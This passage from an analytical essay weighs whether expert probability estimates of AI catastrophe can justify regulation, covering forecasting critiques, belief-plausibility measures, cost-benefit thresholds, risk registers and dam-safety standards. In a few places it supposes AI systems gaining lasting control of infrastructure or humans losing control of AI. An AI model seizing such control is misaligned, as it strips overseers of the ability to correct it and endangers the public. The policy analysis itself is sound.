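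Some researchers have tried to reason from theory, for example by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far less reliable than the physics behind asteroid forecasts, and it leaves open whether people would lose control of such an AI.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons from XPT and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They object to such speculation only when it becomes a percentage. In their view, experts translate vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back.

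A forecaster's good record on other subjects wouldn't solve this, because accuracy scores barely penalise exaggerated forecasts of tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion questions for Brier scores to show reliably that the first is better. Checking how often the events given 1% happen would expose the exaggeration after roughly 2,000 of them, but nobody will ever have that many resolved questions about AI catastrophes.

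The essay's political argument is that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who impose a burdensome rule owe an explanation to the people it affects, and an expert's hunch isn't an adequate one. The essay's example is a restriction on the open release of AI models. People and companies that benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a danger that officials couldn't demonstrate to them.

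Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use forecasts of AI's abilities and of its effects on jobs or military spending. Forecasters can build a track record on such questions, and preparing for unemployment needs less justification than stopping a technology. But even these forecasts can mislead. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

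### What the replies establish

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities for unprecedented events. Hickman had a professional interest in the question because she worked for Metaculus at the time and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute.

Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on estimates too. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and which range they have in mind. A government that rejects a safety measure is also acting on some view of the danger, even if no official writes it down. Its decision implies that the risk is too low to justify the measure, though it doesn't reveal an exact probability.

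She also objects to words such as "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another. Numbers make mistakes easier to find, including one in her own example. She describes a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the sceptic's estimate. The inconsistency would have been harder to notice if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely" and "much more worried".

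Hickman cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence that such forecasts can be useful. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Over the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* and *Al Jazeera* published articles predicting that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but they could draw on earlier invasions and weekly news of troop movements. The example therefore supports short-term forecasts about AI more than estimates of extinction by 2100.

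Another reply is that a government that waits for a track record may wait too long. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. The lack of a track record is therefore no reason to do nothing, but these arguments don't make any of the probability estimates more accurate.

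None of these replies supplies the missing past cases or a tested theory, so the objections about evidence still stand. An official who cites the XPT's 3% estimate for extinction should present it as the median opinion of about 30 people.

Governments still have a duty to justify their policies, but that duty covers decisions not to regulate as well as decisions to regulate. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for reducing them. People exposed to a danger that companies create could reasonably demand to know why there are no rules. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and for that reason they leave aside arguments that the estimates may be too low. That is a political judgement about who should bear the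 consequences of uncertainty, and the weakness of the forecasts doesn't settle it.

The essay's argument is weakest where it moves from calling the estimates unreliable to rejecting restrictions on AI development. As one reader replied, someone who trusts no estimate of the danger can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much its author knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) suggests adding two measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence that an event will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The gap between them represents ignorance.

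Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the sides they saw have stars.

For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

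Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can both give a 25% probability of catastrophe and mean very different things.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who claims to know everything relevant | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who claims to know almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

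Further research would be pointless if the first expert were right and could change everything if the second were.

The same method can help show where two groups disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have had the same Belief, 0.05%. The sceptics would then have had strong evidence against a catastrophe, while the concerned group would have had almost none and admitted to knowing almost nothing. Lohn doesn't claim that this is what they thought, and nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled it. Their written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

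Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the combination rule.

Both of those rules also assume the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts had read the same papers and each reported 15% certainty and 85% ignorance, the rules would give a combined Belief of about 80%, because they would count the same papers ten times. Lohn describes another method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who share evidence, but concedes that having several techniques with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

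An official would still have to decide what to do about the ignorance. The second expert's range in the table, from 0.1% to 99.7%, includes almost any level of risk at which a government might act. Lohn also warns that experts may be no better at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe, which would take little extra effort.

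Scenario planning relies even less on numbers. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on its probability. They recommend using AI forecasts in the same way, to choose which futures to prepare for.

Harford gives the example of planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hardly considered what kind of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and game consoles. Scenarios can reveal that kind of gap in a numerical forecast, but they don't show how much to spend on each danger. A government that can't afford to prepare for everything still has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

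### When the number changes the decision

Suppose a measure costs K and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L. If the probability of the loss is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × f × L. It breaks even when

p = K / (f × L)

A $50 billion measure that cuts the risk of a $100 trillion loss by a tenth breaks even if the initial probability of that loss is 0.5% ($50 billion / $10 trillion).

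| Probability without the measure | Expected loss prevented | Gain after paying $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $30 billion | −$20 billion |
| 2% | $200 billion | $150 billion |
| 17% | $1.7 trillion | $1.65 trillion |

Forecasters who give 2% or 17% would recommend the measure, while those who give 0.3% would recommend against it. A reader of Hanania's post similarly argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is true of this measure, but one that cost $500 billion and had the same effect would break even at 5%, so forecasters who give 17% would recommend it and those who give 2% would not.

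LEAP's median expert gave 0.3% for 2030 and 2% for 2050, and so could reject the $50 billion measure if its protection ended in 2030 but support it if it lasted until 2050. The superforecasters' estimate for 2050 is lower, at 0.88%, but still above the threshold, so they could also support the longer-lasting measure. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration, at 0.12% and 20%, would disagree about it.

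The break-even probability depends just as much on how well the measure works. If the measure removes half the risk, it is worth buying when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, but if it removes only 1% of the risk, that threshold rises to 5%. An official who doesn't know how well the measure works might learn more from studying it than from another survey about catastrophe.

Most published estimates don't help with this. Saeri and colleagues asked about a package of "pragmatic mitigations" but not which ones would work or what they would cost. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that probability, and they want forecasters to estimate outcomes under different policies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests estimating the chance that each of the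 most promising methods for controlling AI succeeds, which would be closer to f than to p.

### Losses that can't be reversed

Putting a dollar value on human extinction can make the probability irrelevant. Counting all the people who might otherwise live in the future could easily make the loss a thousand times larger than $100 trillion. The $50 billion measure would then break even at a probability of one in 200,000, and almost every published estimate would be high enough to justify it.

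Narayanan and Kapoor compare policy based on a small chance of enormous loss to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because being wrong would mean an infinite loss. They add that the problem arises even without counting future generations, since even a 1% risk to billions of living people could seem to justify stopping AI development. Their warning is reasonable, because a method that can justify nearly any measure against any imaginable catastrophe doesn't help a government choose between measures.

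Expected value can also make a permanent loss look too acceptable. Suppose that every ten years a society can take a gamble with a 95% chance of making it 50% richer and a 5% chance of destroying it. Each gamble raises expected wealth by 42.5%, so a government that maximised expected wealth would always accept. After 20 gambles, expected wealth would be nearly 1,200 times as high, but the society would have only a 36% chance of still existing. Many people would prefer to limit the chance of ruin, whatever the potential gain.

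The possibility of learning more complicates the timing. The forecasts of LEAP's median expert imply a risk of about 0.07% a year until 2030, so delaying the $50 billion measure by a year would cost

0.1 × 0.07% × $100 trillion = $7 billion

in expected losses. If a year of research had a one-in-five chance of showing that the measure wouldn't work, waiting would save $10 billion on average, and the delay would be worthwhile. Under rapid AI progress, the same expert's forecasts imply about 0.22% a year. The delay would then cost $22 billion, and the government should act now.

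The calculation assumes that the government could still act effectively a year later. If AI systems could gain lasting control of important infrastructure before anyone died, the chance to act might disappear without an obvious disaster, and waiting would be worse than the calculation suggests. Some early measures are easy to reverse. A government can repeal a reporting rule if the danger turns out to be small, so it needs less evidence to introduce one than to shut down an industry.

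### Forecasts that already assume regulation

A low probability of disaster can depend on the very action that someone wants to call unnecessary. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with a large asteroid on course for Earth. If astronomers were certain that a space agency would deflect it, they could honestly forecast almost no chance of impact, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission because of that forecast.

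The same can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster expects a 0.5% chance of catastrophe with strict regulation and 3.5% without it, and thinks both futures are equally likely. The overall forecast is

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 3.5% = 2%

An official who cites the 2% as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood it, because the forecaster would give 3.5% without regulation and 0.5% with it. The decision should depend on the difference between those two estimates, which readers can't work out from the published 2%.

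LEAP's headline forecasts don't specify any policy. The median expert also gave even odds that a government would restrict an AI release by 2030, so many panellists probably had some government action in mind when they made their forecasts. Readers can't tell from the medians how much this lowered their estimates. The Delphi study avoids this problem by publishing one figure for business as usual and another for pragmatic mitigations.

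The reader with the asteroid example went further and called probabilities useless for AI policy. The reader argued that developers work on controlling their systems anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no realistic world without safety work to use for comparison. But a government deciding on a law only has to compare the world with that law to the same world without it.

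Forecasters may still confuse a law's effect with the effect of the circumstances that led to it, such as a frightening accident. Asking them to compare what happens if a bill passes by one vote with what happens if it fails by one vote would help, since the two scenarios would be nearly identical apart from the law.

### What governments do now

Official documents mostly describe the danger in words. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, describes three expert views on a loss of control over AI: that it is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. A minister couldn't tell from this whether an expert who gives 2% considers the loss of control implausible or a modest risk.

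Bengio and colleagues still write in the 2026 edition that opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". They added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to help policymakers understand what might happen. The executive summary calls it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030, but gives no probabilities. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments have to decide what the forecasts justify.

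The UK's 2023 National Risk Register sorts most dangers, the ones it calls acute, into five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, usually over five years. But it lists AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and gives it no band. LEAP's forecasts for 2030 would have put AI in the second-lowest band using the experts' 0.3%, or the lowest using the superforecasters' 0.1%. The Delphi study's 21.5% would have put it in the second-highest.

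Describing a risk in words can obscure its size. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee considered it almost certain that existential risks from AI would not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not do so within ten. On the scale used by British intelligence analysts, "highly likely" means 80–90%, which would leave a 10–20% chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade. That is close to the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that caused such alarm in 2026. The committee presumably meant a much lower chance, but its wording doesn't rule this one out.

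Recent laws attach duties to types of harm rather than to probability estimates. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that leading AI developers must identify and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and reduce. California's law sets no minimum probability for a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

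Such rules can be worthwhile even if the danger is small. If a reporting requirement cost $100 million and removed only a thousandth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, it would break even if the probability of that loss were 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A requirement that also helped companies prevent ordinary accidents would meet that test, and legislators could support it without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe.

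### Is a 10% chance over five years intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues argue that under "many" risk-governance frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and would probably require action. In their conclusion, they write "most" instead of "many". They cite only two, from the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, both for American dams.

Dam safety guidelines support government action on the estimates if the catastrophe would kill people. The Delphi estimate of a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. The Bureau of Reclamation sees a growing case for action once a dam's chance of failure exceeds one in 10,000 a year, and the Delphi figure is about 210 times that. For industrial sites, Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The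 Delphi figure is about 100 times that limit.

However, limits based on deaths don't apply to the Delphi study's purely financial catastrophes. The guidelines also cover a single dam or industrial site, while the Delphi study assessed a technology used worldwide. Governments tolerate far more harm from whole technologies than from single sites. Road traffic kills more than a million people every year, enough to meet the study's definition of a catastrophe, and governments respond with speed limits and safety standards rather than by banning cars.

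Governments also live with some sudden dangers at this level. The UK's 2023 risk register puts a pandemic in its highest category of impact and gives it a 5–25% chance over five years. The government prepares for one, but no order it gives could reduce the risk to one in 10,000. Calling a risk "intolerable" is most useful when someone controls its source and can be made to reduce it. This is more true of AI than of pandemics, which is a good reason to hold AI developers to a stricter standard.

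If a government applied the dam standard to AI, much of the dispute between forecasters would no longer matter, because both groups' estimates exceed the yearly limit of one in 10,000 (0.01%). LEAP's experts implied a yearly risk of about 0.07% that AI kills a tenth of humanity, seven times the limit, and the superforecasters implied about 0.02%, twice the limit. However, the $50 billion measure that protects only until 2030 would fail the cost-benefit test on either group's figures.

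The Bureau's other guideline gives an absurd result at this scale. The Bureau sees a growing case for action when a risk averages more than one death per thousand years. An event that would kill 800 million people stays below that threshold only if its probability is less than one in 800 billion a year, which nobody could demonstrate for AI or any other global danger.

Dam engineers also rely partly on judgement, but they inspect a particular structure and estimate how likely each step towards failure is, so others can challenge each estimate. If the risk is too high, they can strengthen the dam or lower the water behind it. To regulate AI in the same way, a government would have to require developers to show that their systems are safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead require those who want restrictions to show that the danger is real.
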